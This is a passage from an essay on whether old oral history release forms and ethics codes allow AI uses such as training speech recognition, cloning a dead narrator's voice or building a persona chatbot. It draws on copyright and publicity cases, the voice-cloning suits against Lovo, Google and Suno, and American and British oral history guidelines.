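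The Second Circuit took the same approach thirty years later. FindLaw's *Second Circuit Reversal Regarding Disney's Fantasia On Videocassettes* recounts how Igor Stravinsky licensed Disney in 1939 to record *The Rite of Spring* "in any manner, medium or form" for use in *Fantasia*. When Disney released the film on video in 1991, the music publisher Boosey & Hawkes, which by then held Stravinsky's copyright, objected. The court found the 1939 wording broad enough to include video. Judge Pierre Leval held that a party who wants an exception to the reasonable meaning of a contract has to negotiate for it.

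The publisher Random House lost a similar argument in 2001. Its contracts with William Styron, Kurt Vonnegut and Robert B. Parker, signed between 1961 and 1982, gave it the right to "print, publish and sell the work in book form". Judge Sidney Stein refused its request to stop the start-up Rosetta Books from selling eight of their titles as e-books. The contracts dealt separately with book club editions and reprints, which would have been unnecessary if "book form" covered every kind of book, and the authors had crossed out some of the rights on the printed forms.

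Stein distinguished the film cases because their contracts were much broader and because a film on video is still a film, whereas readers can search an e-book, annotate it and change its type size. He also noted that the studios had made a new work from the material they licensed, while a publisher only presents the author's words. Publishers Weekly's *Court Denies RH Appeal Against Rosetta* (2002) reports that the appeals court let the ruling stand, although it saw some appeal in the argument that an e-book is simply a form of book. Both decisions concerned a temporary order, so neither finally settled who owned the rights.

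How these cases treat future technology is especially relevant to oral history. Some of the Random House contracts covered "Xerox and other forms of copying, either now in use or hereafter developed". Stein read this as permission for new kinds of photocopying only. He also cited a 1991 New York decision, which held that a right to broadcast by television or similar devices "now known or hereafter to be made known" did not cover videocassettes. In both cases, the wording about the future extended only the permission it was attached to.

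On that reasoning, a release that allows an archive to publish an interview in any medium probably covers a website but probably not a voice model. Disney and MGM each won the right to show an existing film in a new medium. Nobody asked the court whether Disney could use the recording to generate new music in Stravinsky's style.

An archive could still cite Friendly's worry about deadlock. If a narrator is dead and nobody can find her heirs, a strict reading of her release form may permanently block a new use. This argument is strong when a strict reading would keep the testimony itself from the public, but much weaker for a voice clone, because the archive can still play the original tape.

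Leval's rule makes sense for Stravinsky, who had the bargaining power to ask for different words. But a retired mill worker given a museum's printed form was unlikely to negotiate, and courts often read ambiguous standard forms against the party that drafted them. State law governs how courts interpret these contracts, so the same sentence might have different effects in Montana and New York.

### Copyright in an interview is not a right over the voice

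Even an archive that owns the whole copyright may have no right to imitate the speaker. The clearest ruling so far is *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.* (Oetken, 2025). It decided which claims two New York voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, could pursue against Lovo, a company that sells synthetic speech. At that stage, a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true.

According to the complaint, a Lovo employee anonymously hired Lehrman through Fiverr, a freelance website, in May 2020. He promised that the company would use the recordings for "research purposes only" and said the research was internal and academic. Lehrman asked for a guarantee, received one and was paid $1,200. Sage received $400 for what she understood to be test scripts for radio advertisements. The actors later heard a podcast narrated in what seemed to be Lehrman's voice. Lovo was selling that voice to subscribers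 as "Kyle Snow", and Sage's as "Sally Coleman".

Most of the copyright argument failed. According to Mondaq's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*, the judge held that copyright prevents people from copying a recording but not from imitating the voice on it. Lovo's clones produced new recordings, so their output did not infringe. *US Court Rules AI Voice Clones Don't Infringe Copyright* (2025), published by the actors' law firm, Pollock Cohen, reports that one federal copyright claim continued and that the judge allowed the actors to rewrite another.

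An archive that owns the copyright in an interview therefore cannot use that copyright to stop a stranger's voice model from speaking in the narrator's voice, though it may be able to object to the copying of the tape. Owning the tape also does not entitle the archive to give an exhibition team a right over her voice.

The actors did better under New York's Civil Rights Law. Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025) describes sections 50 and 51, which prohibit the commercial use of a person's name, portrait, picture or voice without permission. Lovo argued that a recent amendment about digital replicas of dead people meant the law excluded the living. The judge disagreed, because the law had already protected living people and a voice clone is a recognisable representation of someone's identity. Tushnet (2025), in *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*, reads the ruling as largely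 confining such disputes to the right of publicity, a person's right to control the commercial use of their identity. A non-profit museum might answer that its exhibition is not a commercial use.

The judge also let the actors' contract claims go ahead, treating Lovo's promises about research as enforceable terms. This matters for old release forms with a phrase like "scholarly purposes". Under New York law, a promise that restricts use indefinitely must be in writing. Lovo's online messages met that requirement, even though its representatives used screen names. A narrator who relied only on an interviewer's spoken assurance that "just students will hear this" could have more trouble enforcing it, at least in New York.

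Other actors signed contracts before cheap voice cloning was available. Greg Marston, a British actor, recorded his voice for IBM in 2005 under a contract that allowed the company to sell the recordings to others. In 2023 he heard a synthetic version of himself in an online demonstration. Bev Standing, a Canadian actor, recorded material that she understood was for translation and later recognised her voice in TikTok's text-to-speech feature. She sued in 2021, and the parties settled. Marston is a closer parallel than Standing to a narrator who signed away all her rights, because his contract seems to have allowed the sale that led to the clone.

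Actors have become more careful since then. For *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)*, Sharma, Zhou and Berisha (2025) interviewed 20 professional voice actors. One described turning down a job after an agent asked the client to confirm that it would not use the recording for AI and the client refused. Other actors had no agent and had to judge anonymous clients themselves. Narrators of recorded testimony rarely have an agent either.

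Section 927 of California's Labor Code can make a contract term unenforceable if it allows a digital replica to do work that the person would otherwise have done in person. This does not apply if the term includes a "reasonably specific description of the intended uses", or if a lawyer or union negotiated for the person. The rule applies to new performances by replicas from January 2025, so it can affect older contracts. However, it covers agreements for personal or professional services, and an oral history narrator is normally a volunteer describing her own life. The exhibition team in Request B is not replacing work the narrator would have done. Archives could still use the "reasonably specific" standard in new release forms, since it is demanding but workable.

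### Voice law in 2026

Several lawsuits may clarify the American position. Coats (2026) reports in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* that a California judge rejected Google's attempt to end the broadcaster David Greene's lawsuit over a voice in NotebookLM, the company's AI research tool. The ruling allows Greene to pursue the claim but does not decide it. Like a narrator whose interviews are online, Greene has hours of recorded speech that anyone can find.

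The musicians Jason Isbell and David Lowery have brought a class action against Suno, which generates songs on request. *Suno steals Artist Identities, Jason Isbell wants to stop it* (Houghton, 2026) describes the case as a dispute over artists' identities. *Your voice is not a genre* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026) reports that users can type in a musician's name and receive songs, descriptions and cover art that evoke that person, and that a federal judge in Massachusetts let the case continue in November. The musicians rely on the publicity laws of more than a dozen states. Request C raises a similar problem, since a persona model can exploit the narrator's name and manner without using any sound from the tape.

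Other cases concern training itself, as in Request A. MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reports that book narrators and others allege Google and Meta used their voices to develop AI systems, and that the companies have asked federal judges to dismiss the claims. The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit over AI voice training* (2026) describes suits against nine companies accused of collecting users' recordings for training without consent. If the plaintiffs win, archives will need to be more cautious about supplying training data, even for software that never imitates anyone.

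Members of both houses of Congress reintroduced the NO FAKES bill in April 2025. It would give every individual a right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness. A living person could license a replica for up to ten years at a time, in a signed document with a reasonably specific description of its uses. The right would continue for ten years after death, and longer if the heirs kept using the voice or likeness publicly. A museum would probably invoke the bill's exceptions for some documentary, historical and biographical uses.

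State laws on the use of dead people's voices and likenesses mostly protect celebrities. New York and California require that the person's voice or likeness had commercial value at death or acquired it because of the death, and New York's law applies only to people who died on or after 29 May 2021. The commercial value requirement has some logic, because famous people are more likely to attract commercial imitators. But a company could face less legal risk from the family of a mill worker than from the family of a film star.

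Other countries' laws differ. The Tokyo Ticker reports that Japan has recognised protection for voices in an anime voice actor's case involving TikTok. Denmark's government proposed in 2025 to amend its copyright law so that people could object to realistic digital imitations of their voice and appearance, with protection lasting 50 years after death. Britain has no general right of publicity, but its copyright law lets a narrator keep certain moral rights after she assigns her copyright. The East Midlands archive says these protect her against "editing or alterations which distort what they have actually said". She could invoke that right against somebody who cut up her tape to reverse its meaning. A chatbot's invented answer is harder to challenge this way, because it may not alter any of her recorded words. European data protection law applies a separate test for new purposes, which a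 later section explains.

### Terms of use for visitors

Archives can also restrict what visitors do with a recording. The USC Shoah Foundation's *Terms of Use* (revised February 2026) allow personal, educational and non-commercial use of its online archive, but prohibit downloading material or preparing derivative works. Copying an interview beyond what the law permits requires written permission, which the Foundation may refuse for any reason.

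Older rules assumed that users would write books. Columbia University's *Oral History Restrictions* (2003, revised 2011) allows researchers to photocopy entire interviews but requires permission to quote them in a published work or commercial production. Researchers must submit the pages that contain the quotation, plus the three pages before and the three after. Staff can judge from these pages whether an author has treated a narrator fairly. They could not check a persona model this way, because it composes new replies for every visitor.

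Visitors' terms are easier to change than releases, because an archive doesn't have to find the people who signed. The archive in the 1984 case could forbid cloning from its website this week. The ban would not recover copies people have downloaded since 2009, and a company that collected audio automatically might never have agreed to the terms.

The terms also protect the archive more directly than the narrator. The Shoah Foundation's agreement excludes third-party beneficiaries, so a survivor could not enforce it against a visitor who cloned her voice. The agreement also does not limit what the Foundation itself may license, and commercial developers can already obtain the MALACH recordings.

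### The 1984 form

The mill worker's form allows "scholarly and educational" use, and her archive has to decide what that covers. The phrase doesn't mention a medium, which was normal at the time. The website already depends on reading it broadly, though Friendly's approach and the educational purpose give the archive a reasonable argument for doing so.

The form probably covers Request A if a university or the archive trains the recogniser for research and nobody shares the clips. A company that planned to sell the recogniser would have a weaker case, and the pending lawsuits could weaken it further.

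The exhibition in Request B counts as educational, but the form lets the archive use an interview and does not mention her voice apart from it. After *Lovo*, the archive's copyright does not give it that right either. Yet it is hard to name anyone who could successfully sue. She died in 2011, too early for New York's law on dead people's voices to cover her, and her voice probably had no commercial value when she died. Under the NO FAKES bill, her protection would have ended in 2021 unless her family had been using her voice in public. The archive would be using her voice in a way she did not authorise, but the law in many states would not clearly prevent it.

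Request C has slightly better support because the developer would work from a transcript that the archive may be entitled to copy and adapt. If the form transferred her copyright, the archive could probably let a developer put the transcript in a prompt for an educational project. That permission would cover the copying, but it would not let the developer attribute new opinions to her, because she could not have transferred a copyright in statements that did not exist.

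Archives may overlook that a speaker's daughter might be able to end the copyright grant in her mother's release. Section 203 of the US Copyright Act lets authors, or their surviving spouses and descendants, end a copyright grant made since 1978, even if the contract prohibits it. They can normally do so for five years, starting 35 years after the grant. If the grant covers publication, the five years may start as late as 40 years after it. For a form signed in 1984, the period would run from 2019 to 2024, which has passed, or as late as 2024 to 2029.

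Heirs must give at least two years' notice, so the daughter would need to act by the end of 2027. She might also need the interviewer's agreement if the interviewer and her mother had both signed the grant and a court treated the interview as a joint work. If she succeeded, she would control the copyright in her mother's words and the archive would need her permission for new adaptations, but she would not gain a right over her mother's voice.

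An archive may also choose to do less than its release form permits. Columbia's staff concluded that the people who wrote their older agreements had not foreseen the internet. They believe the university might be legally entitled to post those interviews online, but without explicit permission they restrict certain collections to campus. One of these contains interviews with people who had been homeless. The staff put the narrators' control over their own stories ahead of reaching the wider audience the collection was meant for.

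## The control oral historians promise narrators

Columbia's caution about its older interviews fits the ethics of oral history, which give narrators more say over an interview than copyright law does. National associations publish those ethics as codes, which can guide an archivist answering a developer's request but can't stop a software company from copying a recording that is already online.

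### Shared authority

Oral historians often describe the narrator's position with the phrase "a shared authority", from the title of a 1990 book of essays by the American historian Michael Frisch. In *From "A Shared Authority" to "A Shared AI-thority"*, a lecture at Osaka University, Frisch (2025) explains that the interviewer and narrator make the meaning of an interview together, by talking, so they share the authority over it from the start and neither can hand it out. Many readers have instead taken the phrase to mean that historians and museums hold authority over the past and ought to give the public some of it. Frisch also points out that "authority" contains the word "author". An interviewer can't be the author of someone else's memories, but the narrator isn't quite the author either, because she is answering the interviewer's questions, and sometimes resisting or ignoring them.

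When an interviewer asked the mill worker about her job in 1984, she decided how to answer. If a visitor in 2026 asks the chatbot in Request C about a strike that never came up on the tape, nobody who worked in the mill decides what it says. An oral historian who accepts Frisch's account therefore has a reason to distrust the reply, even if it sounds like her and happens to be right.

Frisch and his colleagues rework interviews by turning automatic transcripts into several shorter versions. One transcript, of a man who had unloaded grain on the Buffalo waterfront and whose wife kept interrupting with her own recollections, ran to 130 almost unreadable pages. The corrected version was 40 pages and left nothing out. For other interviews they make digests between 25% and 40% as long as the full transcript, and shorter thematic ones entirely in the speaker's own words. Time codes link each version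 to the recording, so a reader who doubts the editing can go back and listen. A persona model could offer the same links for subjects the narrator had discussed, but its other replies would have no recording to link to.

According to the Institute of Historical Research in London, the national codes of New Zealand, Australia and the United States rest on a commitment to shared authority, and all stress the rights of the person interviewed. That emphasis took time to develop. Gluck (2025), who sat on the task force behind the current American code, writes that in the 1980s a more diverse generation of practitioners and the influence of feminist work set off a debate about the purpose of oral history. One possible answer was that it produced primary source documents. The mill worker's interviewer taped her during that debate and may have seen the cassette simply as a document for later scholars.

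### What a narrator can change or refuse

The American code is a set of documents that the Oral History Association adopted in 2018 and reissued in 2025. The Oral History Association's *OHA Statement on Ethics* (2025) describes several powers that a narrator may have after the recording stops:

- to review the recording or transcript, and approve it;
- to correct mistakes and add clarifications;
- to delete or restrict passages;
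- to close the whole interview until a set date;
- to refuse to release it at all.

Projects can choose among these options, and much of the wording is cautious. For example, interviewers should offer a review "whenever possible". The statement is firmer about publication, which must wait until the narrator formally authorises it.

Some archives let narrators set conditions that last much longer. Oral History Victoria, in Australia, gives two examples: closing an interview for 50 years or until the narrator's death, and requiring the archive to contact her before giving anyone access and to tell her about future projects. The mill worker could have used a condition like that to refuse the website in 2009, but it would have helped less with the three requests, which arrived after her death.

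Nearly all these powers apply to the recording, and narrators normally use them before the public hears it. A narrator can't use them to approve replies that a program has not yet composed. A correction protects her only if the developer works from the corrected version, but someone building a voice model wants the original audio, which may still contain a passage she struck from the transcript.

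Deleting a passage from an interview may not stop a persona model from talking about a subject the narrator chose to leave out. Suppose the mill worker had cut her complaints about a foreman but kept the rest of her account of his department. A model might infer from what remained that she disliked him, or it might equally tell visitors that they got on well.

The Oral History Association's *For Participants in Oral History Interviews* (2025) tells narrators that they can restrict or change an interview after recording it, and in many cases withdraw it even after signing an agreement. It also warns them that full removal may be impossible once the interview is public or in an archive, because other people may already have quoted or used it. Interviewers should, if they can, give a date after which withdrawal becomes difficult. A later section covers the harder case of a model that has already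 learned from the recording.

### The warning about future uses

The Statement on Ethics also tells interviewers to prepare narrators for losing control. Before the interview, they must explain the project's goals and risks and tell narrators that an accessible interview can be used "in any number of ways, by any number of potential users". A footnote gives examples, including books, museum and web exhibits, school teaching, plays, ballet, opera and monologues, and ends with "and others". Interviewers should avoid promises they can't keep.

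A developer could reasonably argue that this warning covers generative models. Its wording has no limit, the footnote is obviously incomplete, and the examples already include performances that nobody would mistake for a faithful record. A narrator who hears the warning and still agrees to publication has accepted that strangers will use her interview in ways she can't predict. The warning would mean very little if it covered only the uses she could already imagine.

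But the interviewer gives the warning alongside the risks of taking part, and warning someone of a risk is different from getting her permission to cause it. A surgeon who mentions the danger of infection has not obtained consent to operate with dirty instruments. The association is telling interviewers to be honest about what other people might do, which does not give those people permission to do it.

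The warning also dates from 2018, so nobody can assume that an interviewer gave it to a mill worker in 1984. Requests B and C would therefore need another justification even if the developer's reading were correct. The developer has a better case with a narrator who heard the warning last year and had probably used a chatbot herself.

Under the same statement, people who use an interview once it is public should keep their analyses "true to the words and meanings offered by the narrator", and should not quote her out of context or distort what she meant. They may reach conclusions she would have rejected, as long as they draw them from evidence and cite it.

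That still lets a historian write that the mill worker would probably have opposed a later strike, give reasons from the tape, and let readers judge. A persona model can make the same inference but presents it as her opinion. Visitors would hear "I was against it" without learning that this was inferred from her other remarks. Read this way, the statement rules out Request C whenever the chatbot goes beyond the transcript, and Request B for any sentence she never said. It barely applies to Request A, since a speech recogniser makes no claims about her.

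The Oral History Association's core principles provide a second objection to the developer's reading. They call for ongoing consent from the first meeting until the "creation of end products". If a chatbot counts as an end product, its developer needs consent for it. But the phrase could mean only what the original project made, such as a transcript or a documentary. The Statement on Ethics supports that narrower meaning, because it treats the core of the process as complete once the narrator has approved the interview and there are plans for keeping it. An archive that sought new consent for every book and school lesson could hardly function. Ongoing consent therefore gives weaker support for refusing Request C than the rule about staying true to the narrator does.

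The Oral History Association's *Guidelines for Social Justice Oral History Work* (2025), adopted in 2022, address new technology more clearly, although the association wrote them for social justice projects. They recommend "rolling consent", task force member Amaka Okechukwu's term for having project staff go back to the narrator when somebody wants to use the interview outside the original understanding. One example is a technological or exhibition decision that nobody explained at the time, which describes Requests B and C almost exactly.

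The task force also criticised the standard deed of gift because it assumes that a narrator should give her story away and lets the recipient decide what "gift" means. It proposed automatic shared copyright instead. The guidelines concentrate on vulnerable communities, whose members may face harassment or surveillance, but the task force considered its approach central to all oral history. Rolling consent requires someone to ask, and although the guidelines would give heirs access to every form of the interview, they don't clearly let heirs consent on a dead narrator's behalf.

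The guide for narrators addresses the mill worker's situation most closely. It says that changes in technologies and institutions may affect how an archive preserves an interview and makes it accessible, and that the people in charge should respect the narrator's "initial intent" as far as possible. Her intent was presumably that students and scholars would learn about the mill from her. A website serves that purpose reasonably well, and a recogniser that makes interviews easier to search might too. A chatbot might bring her more listeners than the cassette did, but part of what they learned would not come from her.

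### An actor's monologue and a chatbot

The mention of monologues helps the developer of Request C more than anything in the release forms does. An actor who performs a monologue from an oral history says "I" on behalf of a narrator, with gestures and tones that may not be hers. The playwright may have cut, reordered and added to her words. The association only asks interviewers to tell the narrator that such productions can happen, and doesn't require her separate agreement to each one. Ballets and operas differ more from the recording than most chatbots do, so oral historians who accept an opera about a mill worker need a reason to reject a program that talks like a mill worker.

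People watching a play can see that the actor is a different person, and the programme names the playwright. A cloned voice removes the most obvious sign that somebody else is speaking. A wall label would help, though visitors who have just read it may still hear the voice as the narrator's.

A play also has a script, so an archivist or the narrator's daughter can read the whole text before the first performance and object to a line. A chatbot's operator can test a few hundred questions, but visitors will ask others. The playwright also chose every line and can explain why, as Frisch expects of anyone who edits interviews. The developer of a persona model can explain the instructions and source material, but not why the program gave a visitor a particular answer.

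The audience's questions matter most. Unlike theatregoers, visitors to Request C's exhibit would routinely ask the character questions, such as whether she supported the union, and go home believing that they had her answer.

Some of these differences depend on how the exhibition team designs the exhibit. In Request B, the team could limit the cloned voice to a fixed script from her transcript, perhaps to replace a passage that tape hiss has spoiled. That would be faithful to her words and fairly close to a monologue. But an actor could read the same lines without leaving behind a voice model that can say anything else, so the team would have to explain why it needed her voice in particular.

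For Request C, the developer could borrow a different practice from the theatre and create a composite mill worker from many interviews, with an invented name and a clear label saying she is fictional. Visitors could ask her anything without mistaking her replies for one real woman's testimony. The other narrators' consent would still matter, but the program would no longer assign opinions to a real, named person.

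A playwright who kept the mill worker's name and gave her invented opinions about her daughter would be doing much the same as the chatbot. The rule about being faithful to a narrator's words and meanings makes more sense as a limit on what people attribute to her, whether they use actors or software. The rule mentions analyses and quotations, so a playwright could fairly read that sentence as not covering plays, but the sentence before it calls for honest and respectful use in general.

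### The British rule

Britain's Oral History Society is stricter. Its guide for interviewers and archives, *Is your oral history legal and ethical?* (Ward 2003), calls it unethical, and in many cases illegal, to use an interview without informed consent that makes the nature of the use "clear and explicit". Its advice on confidential information adds that forms should state the uses, and that any other use needs the consent of the interviewee "or successors". These requirements apply regardless of who owns the tape or the copyright.

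Under that rule, the mill worker's archive would need to ask her daughter about Requests B and C, because a form with only the words "scholarly and educational" does not describe a cloned voice or a chatbot. The archive might defend Request A as research if a university were training the recogniser. American interviewers warn narrators that nobody can foresee every use. Under Ward's guide, the archive is also responsible for asking again when an unforeseen use appears.

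The British rule gives a narrator much more protection in principle, but it depends on finding people, and Ward admits that seeking permission years later is usually very time-consuming and often impossible. The guide makes an exception for speech recorded before August 1989, a period when British copyright law did not clearly cover it. If the speaker has died, or the archive has tried and failed to reach the speaker or relatives, it could publish the recorded speech without permission after careful thought, provided that doing so is unlikely to harm anyone's interests. An archive could extend the same reasoning to Request A, but it would be difficult to conclude that nobody had an interest in Request C while her daughter was alive.

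British guidance gives living narrators a strong say in how their recordings are used, even after they sign. Ward advises archives to find an alternative if a living narrator significantly objects to a public use, whether or not the law supports the objection. Interviewers also have a duty to tell narrators about new circumstances that affect the arrangements for their interview, which would surely include a proposal to clone their voice.

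A version of the Oral History Society's *Ethical Guidelines* that was online in 2007 includes a rule that nobody should pass copies of substantial portions of an interview to others without the interviewee's knowledge, even if the interviewee has transferred copyright. Under this rule, an archive would have to tell living narrators before sending whole tapes to a developer, whatever the developer planned to build. The American documents contain no equally plain rule about handing over recordings.

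The same guidelines recommend limiting access restrictions to thirty years from the date of recording. If the mill worker had lived in Britain and closed her interview in 1984, a thirty-year restriction would have ended in 2014, before voice cloning was cheap. Archivists set such limits to avoid storing tapes that nobody may hear. Ward similarly warns against complicated or long-term restrictions.

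"Clear and explicit" is also a hard standard for new forms to meet. A box marked "artificial intelligence" would fail it, since a tick could mean agreeing to a better transcript or to a lifelike imitation of the narrator. Separate boxes for the three requests would come closer, but an interviewer would still have to explain what each one involves, and a form can't list uses that nobody has thought of yet.

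### The debate over AI since 2024

Oral historians began to discuss these questions as a profession in July 2024, when the US-based Oral History Association held a five-day online symposium. The programme, *AI in OH* (2024), lists ten sessions, six of them mainly about transcription, indexing and other ways of processing interviews. Only a few speakers discussed software that might talk as a narrator.

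For decades, oral historians have added context to interviews. They moved from transcripts to audio, which carries emotion, then to video, which shows body language, and finally to websites with background material. Mary Larson of Oklahoma State University, a former president of the association, accepted that large collections make valuable research possible, but asked whether putting interviews into language models would undo that work.

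The speech corpora described earlier show what Larson had in mind. A short training clip may leave out the question that prompted the answer and the hesitation before it. This matters little if the software only learns what words sound like, but far more for a persona model, which might confidently repeat a remark that the narrator made reluctantly, after the interviewer had asked twice.

Jane Collings of the University of California, Los Angeles, suggested that archives might one day need to keep some interviews away from AI, much as countries store spare seeds in a vault in Svalbard, Norway, in case crops fail. Full-length interviews, with their contradictions and digressions, would preserve human ways of thinking that AI summaries lose. Collings wondered whether oral historians, who have long tried to make hidden voices heard, might come to prefer keeping some of them hidden.

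Sealing an interview would reliably prevent all three requests, but most narrators expected people to hear them, and no one could use a sealed tape to correct an invented account. Sealing would also come too late for recordings that are already online, like the mill worker's. Collings's proposal makes most sense for interviews that are still offline, particularly where a narrator spoke about things that could hurt living people.

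Other speakers saw more promise in the technology. Mary Gordon presented a system for storing family and company interviews and discussed the requirements and ethics of simulating conversations with dead relatives. Gordon asked how the necessary database would differ from those that archives already keep. The two might hardly differ, so an archive could be asked for a persona model even if it never planned to make one possible.

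Daniel McMullan, a programmer who oversees more than 400 interviews, wanted to use oral historians' corrections to teach AI about local speech and customs. He also proposed storing the resulting data on a blockchain, a shared ledger designed to prevent later changes. This would protect against tampering, but it would be poorly suited to interviews that narrators are entitled to correct or close.

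Switchboard was being designed as a chatbot that would interview currently and formerly incarcerated transgender people by telephone. Its designers hoped that sharing stories would relieve the isolation of prison. Whatever the risks of a machine interviewer, people who speak to Switchboard can learn about the AI before they say anything, which the mill worker could not do.

One of the symposium's roundtables raised a more basic doubt about codes of ethics. Crystal Mun-hye Baik, of the University of California, Riverside, has argued that the profession's emphasis on guidelines and best practices marginalises Indigenous and racialised communities. Baik wanted historians to understand their care for a story through the relationships in which people tell it. On that view, adding a sentence about chatbots to the Statement on Ethics would not solve the problem. The argument is persuasive where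 interviewers and communities still know each other, but many archives hold tapes from projects whose staff have all gone, and a written rule may be the only protection those narrators have.

Anna Sheftel and Stacey Zembrzycki spoke at the same session about "interactive biographies" of Holocaust survivors, which are retrieval systems that museums present as holograms, and about how AI had affected their own work with survivors in Montreal. Douglas Boyd of the University of Kentucky discussed how AI complicates informed consent and access.

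Boyd returned to access in the Spring 2026 issue of the *Oral History Review*, the Oral History Association's journal. The *February 2026 OHA Newsletter* (2026) announced a special section of three articles on AI. Its roundtable centres on the essay "Oral History Is Not Just Data". According to the newsletter, Boyd's response looks back on how he created OHMS, free software that lets people read a transcript online and jump to the matching moment in the recording. He describes access as a benefit that also brings ethical problems.

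SpeakEZ, a closed system, keeps archivists from accidentally giving permission to reuse interviews, which can happen with a free transcription service. It can't protect an interview after the archive publishes it, and it doesn't restrict what the archive itself licenses.

Another response, *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI), Oral History, and Labor* (Louwerse and Smith, 2026), discusses work. The Audio Transcription Center closed in December 2025 after 60 years in business, and its former vice president's new company sells both raw AI transcripts and transcripts checked by people. A transcriber is often the first person after the interviewer to listen to a whole interview, and may notice a sensitive passage that software would simply type out.

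The journal has also published work that treats interviews as data, including an August 2025 article by Simmons and colleagues on training speech recognisers with Black elders' interviews. The two positions are compatible if "not just data" means that an archive may allow some computation while still owing the narrator something. Pandza defends a version of that view in *New article on using AI to organize and curate large collections*, also in the *Oral History Review*. His experiments began with an attempt to clone the singer Alanis Morissette and led to the digital archive of the Obama Presidency Oral History. He argues that computers can give curators a "healthy distance" from a large collection, which then helps them read individual interviews more closely. At the 2024 symposium he had described using AI to find names and topics across interviews, and perhaps to reveal curators' biases.

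Frisch took a similar position in Osaka, welcoming AI as a way around the cost of transcription but warning that it would do harm if it replaced attentive listening. Both historians were discussing tools that lead people back to the recording. Their arguments support Request A, at least where the recogniser will help people find and hear interviews. They offer little support for Request C, since its visitors could talk to the chatbot without hearing any of the tape.

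In the United States, the Oral History Association's Statement on Ethics, core principles, guide for narrators and social justice guidelines do not mention AI, even in their 2025 editions. The association's *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI Transcription for Oral Historians* (2026) advertised an online session on 21 July to help members decide whether AI transcription suits their projects, with privacy and informed consent among the topics. Interviewers can go further without a new code by adding voice models and chatbots to the plays and the ballet they mention in the warning before each interview. Narrators could then refuse those uses before the recording starts.

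## What happened when earlier interviews were put to new uses

A better warning protects only people who have not yet been interviewed. Narrators already on tape depend on how archives handle new uses, which can be judged by how they handled earlier ones. Archives recorded many of their interviews before the web existed. Since it arrived, police, scholars and publishers have also used old material in ways the people in it did not expect.

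### Old tapes on the web

Before the web, the effort of reaching recordings protected narrators from most strangers. McCartney (2017), in *The Evolution and Issues Encountered in Providing Meaningful and Useful Online Access*, describes how researchers used recordings at the University of Alaska Fairbanks in that period. They had to know that the collection existed, travel to Fairbanks and find an office two floors underground, where they listened to the tape while someone searched the filing cabinets for a summary. A narrator who agreed to "scholarly" use in those conditions was in practice agreeing to be heard by a handful of determined listeners.

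By 1998 some archivists could see that this would change. *Reflections on Oral History in the New Millennium* (Gluck, Ritchie and Eynon, 1999) records the objections they raised at the 1998 meeting of the Oral History Association. They worried about narrators' privacy, and about strangers manipulating recordings once the archive could no longer see who was using them. They also doubted that an old deed of gift let an archive post an interview online without asking the narrator or next of kin. These objections apply equally to Request B, although in 1998 manipulating a recording mostly meant cutting and rearranging it.

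Donald Ritchie, a historian at the US Senate, thought archives might need to notify living narrators. He considered it excessive to trace next of kin, whose wishes might conflict with the narrator's own. He also asked whether narrators had expected only the occasional scholar to hear them, or had hoped to leave something for posterity. Rubel, in *Accessing Their Voice from Anywhere*, similarly argues on legal grounds for wider access, because most narrators meant future scholars to use their interviews.

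Ritchie expected most online readers to look for particular facts rather than read a whole interview, which would limit how much strangers learned about any one narrator. That limit depends on how people read, and doesn't apply to a program that collects audio from every interview it can find for a speech corpus.

Sherna Berger Gluck, who directed the oral history program at California State University, Long Beach, was warier than Ritchie. She had recently chaired the association's committee on new technologies, and wrote that many oral historians had "grave reservations" about putting entire recordings online. She suggested CD-ROMs instead, which archives could lend or sell under the restrictions they already placed on transcripts. She still wanted more people to hear the tapes, because transcripts omit silences and tone of voice and hide much of what passes between interviewer and narrator.

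She went on to help build the Virtual Oral/Aural History Archive. As Gluck announced in *Southern Californian Oral History*, it put 300 hours of original recordings on the web, a step she had hesitated over. The speakers included women who had worked in the garment industry and men who had fought to desegregate two Los Angeles unions during the Second World War. According to L.A. as Subject, a directory of collections about the city, the archive later held more than 1,000 hours that anyone could play at any time.

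The Virtual Oral/Aural History Archive invited visitors to hear each narrator's voice, pitch, rhythm and emotion. These qualities are a good reason to publish sound as well as text, but they are also much of what a voice model copies. The archive had divided the interviews into short segments with summaries so that listeners could find a passage, which would also make the recordings easier to prepare as training data. Gluck had considered the risks that oral historians knew about at the time, which did not include cheap voice cloning.

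The original website's hardware and software stopped being viable after ten years, and staff moved the interviews to a new system. California State University's *Long Beach Area History*, which holds some of them, was last updated in November 2025.

### What narrators said when archives asked

The Los Angeles Times' *Modern challenges greet oral historians meeting in Little Tokyo* (2011) asked what people interviewed in the 1950s would have said about posting their stories on the internet. In 2000, Karen Brewster, a librarian at the University of Alaska Fairbanks, studied how other archives handled the problem, and the university decided to tell people its plans and ask their permission.

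*Creative Solutions Found to Allow Online Access to the University of Alaska* (McCartney, 2025) describes a collection of over 16,000 recordings. Thousands have no release, and most of the signed releases predate the internet. Staff traced narrators or their surviving relatives and asked to publish the interviews in a series of online exhibits called Project Jukebox. Very few people refused. When someone did, staff left the interview in the collection but kept it out of the exhibits.

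This is the best evidence here for Ritchie's view that narrators wanted an audience, but it comes only from people staff could find, in a state where members of small communities tend to know one another or be related. The university also asked radio stations and historical societies to license tapes they had donated, and none declined. Their agreement shows less about what the speakers wanted, since a society can answer only for itself, and most of the people on the societies' tapes had died by then.

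Staff could not search as thoroughly for every narrator in the collection. In 2012 McCartney attended a workshop where John Neuenschwander, a judge and oral historian, said that in a lawsuit over an interview with no release, he would rule for a researcher or archive that could document a good-faith search for the narrator or next of kin. The Alaska staff now make three attempts, record each on a spreadsheet, and then consider posting the interview. Neuenschwander's opinion concerned a hypothetical case, so the rule may not protect an archive elsewhere.

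Kimberly Springer told a workshop in 2022 that Columbia staff had tried for about a year to reach the heirs of narrators without releases, but had not gotten enough results. Springer concluded that such recordings belong to a collective memory and should be accessible.

All these searches were for permission to let people hear what a narrator had said. Nobody in Alaska asked families whether a program could speak for their relatives, so the small number of refusals doesn't show whether they would have agreed to that. McCartney's team has begun to wonder whether its forms need a clause on AI, but has no clear idea what the clause would say.

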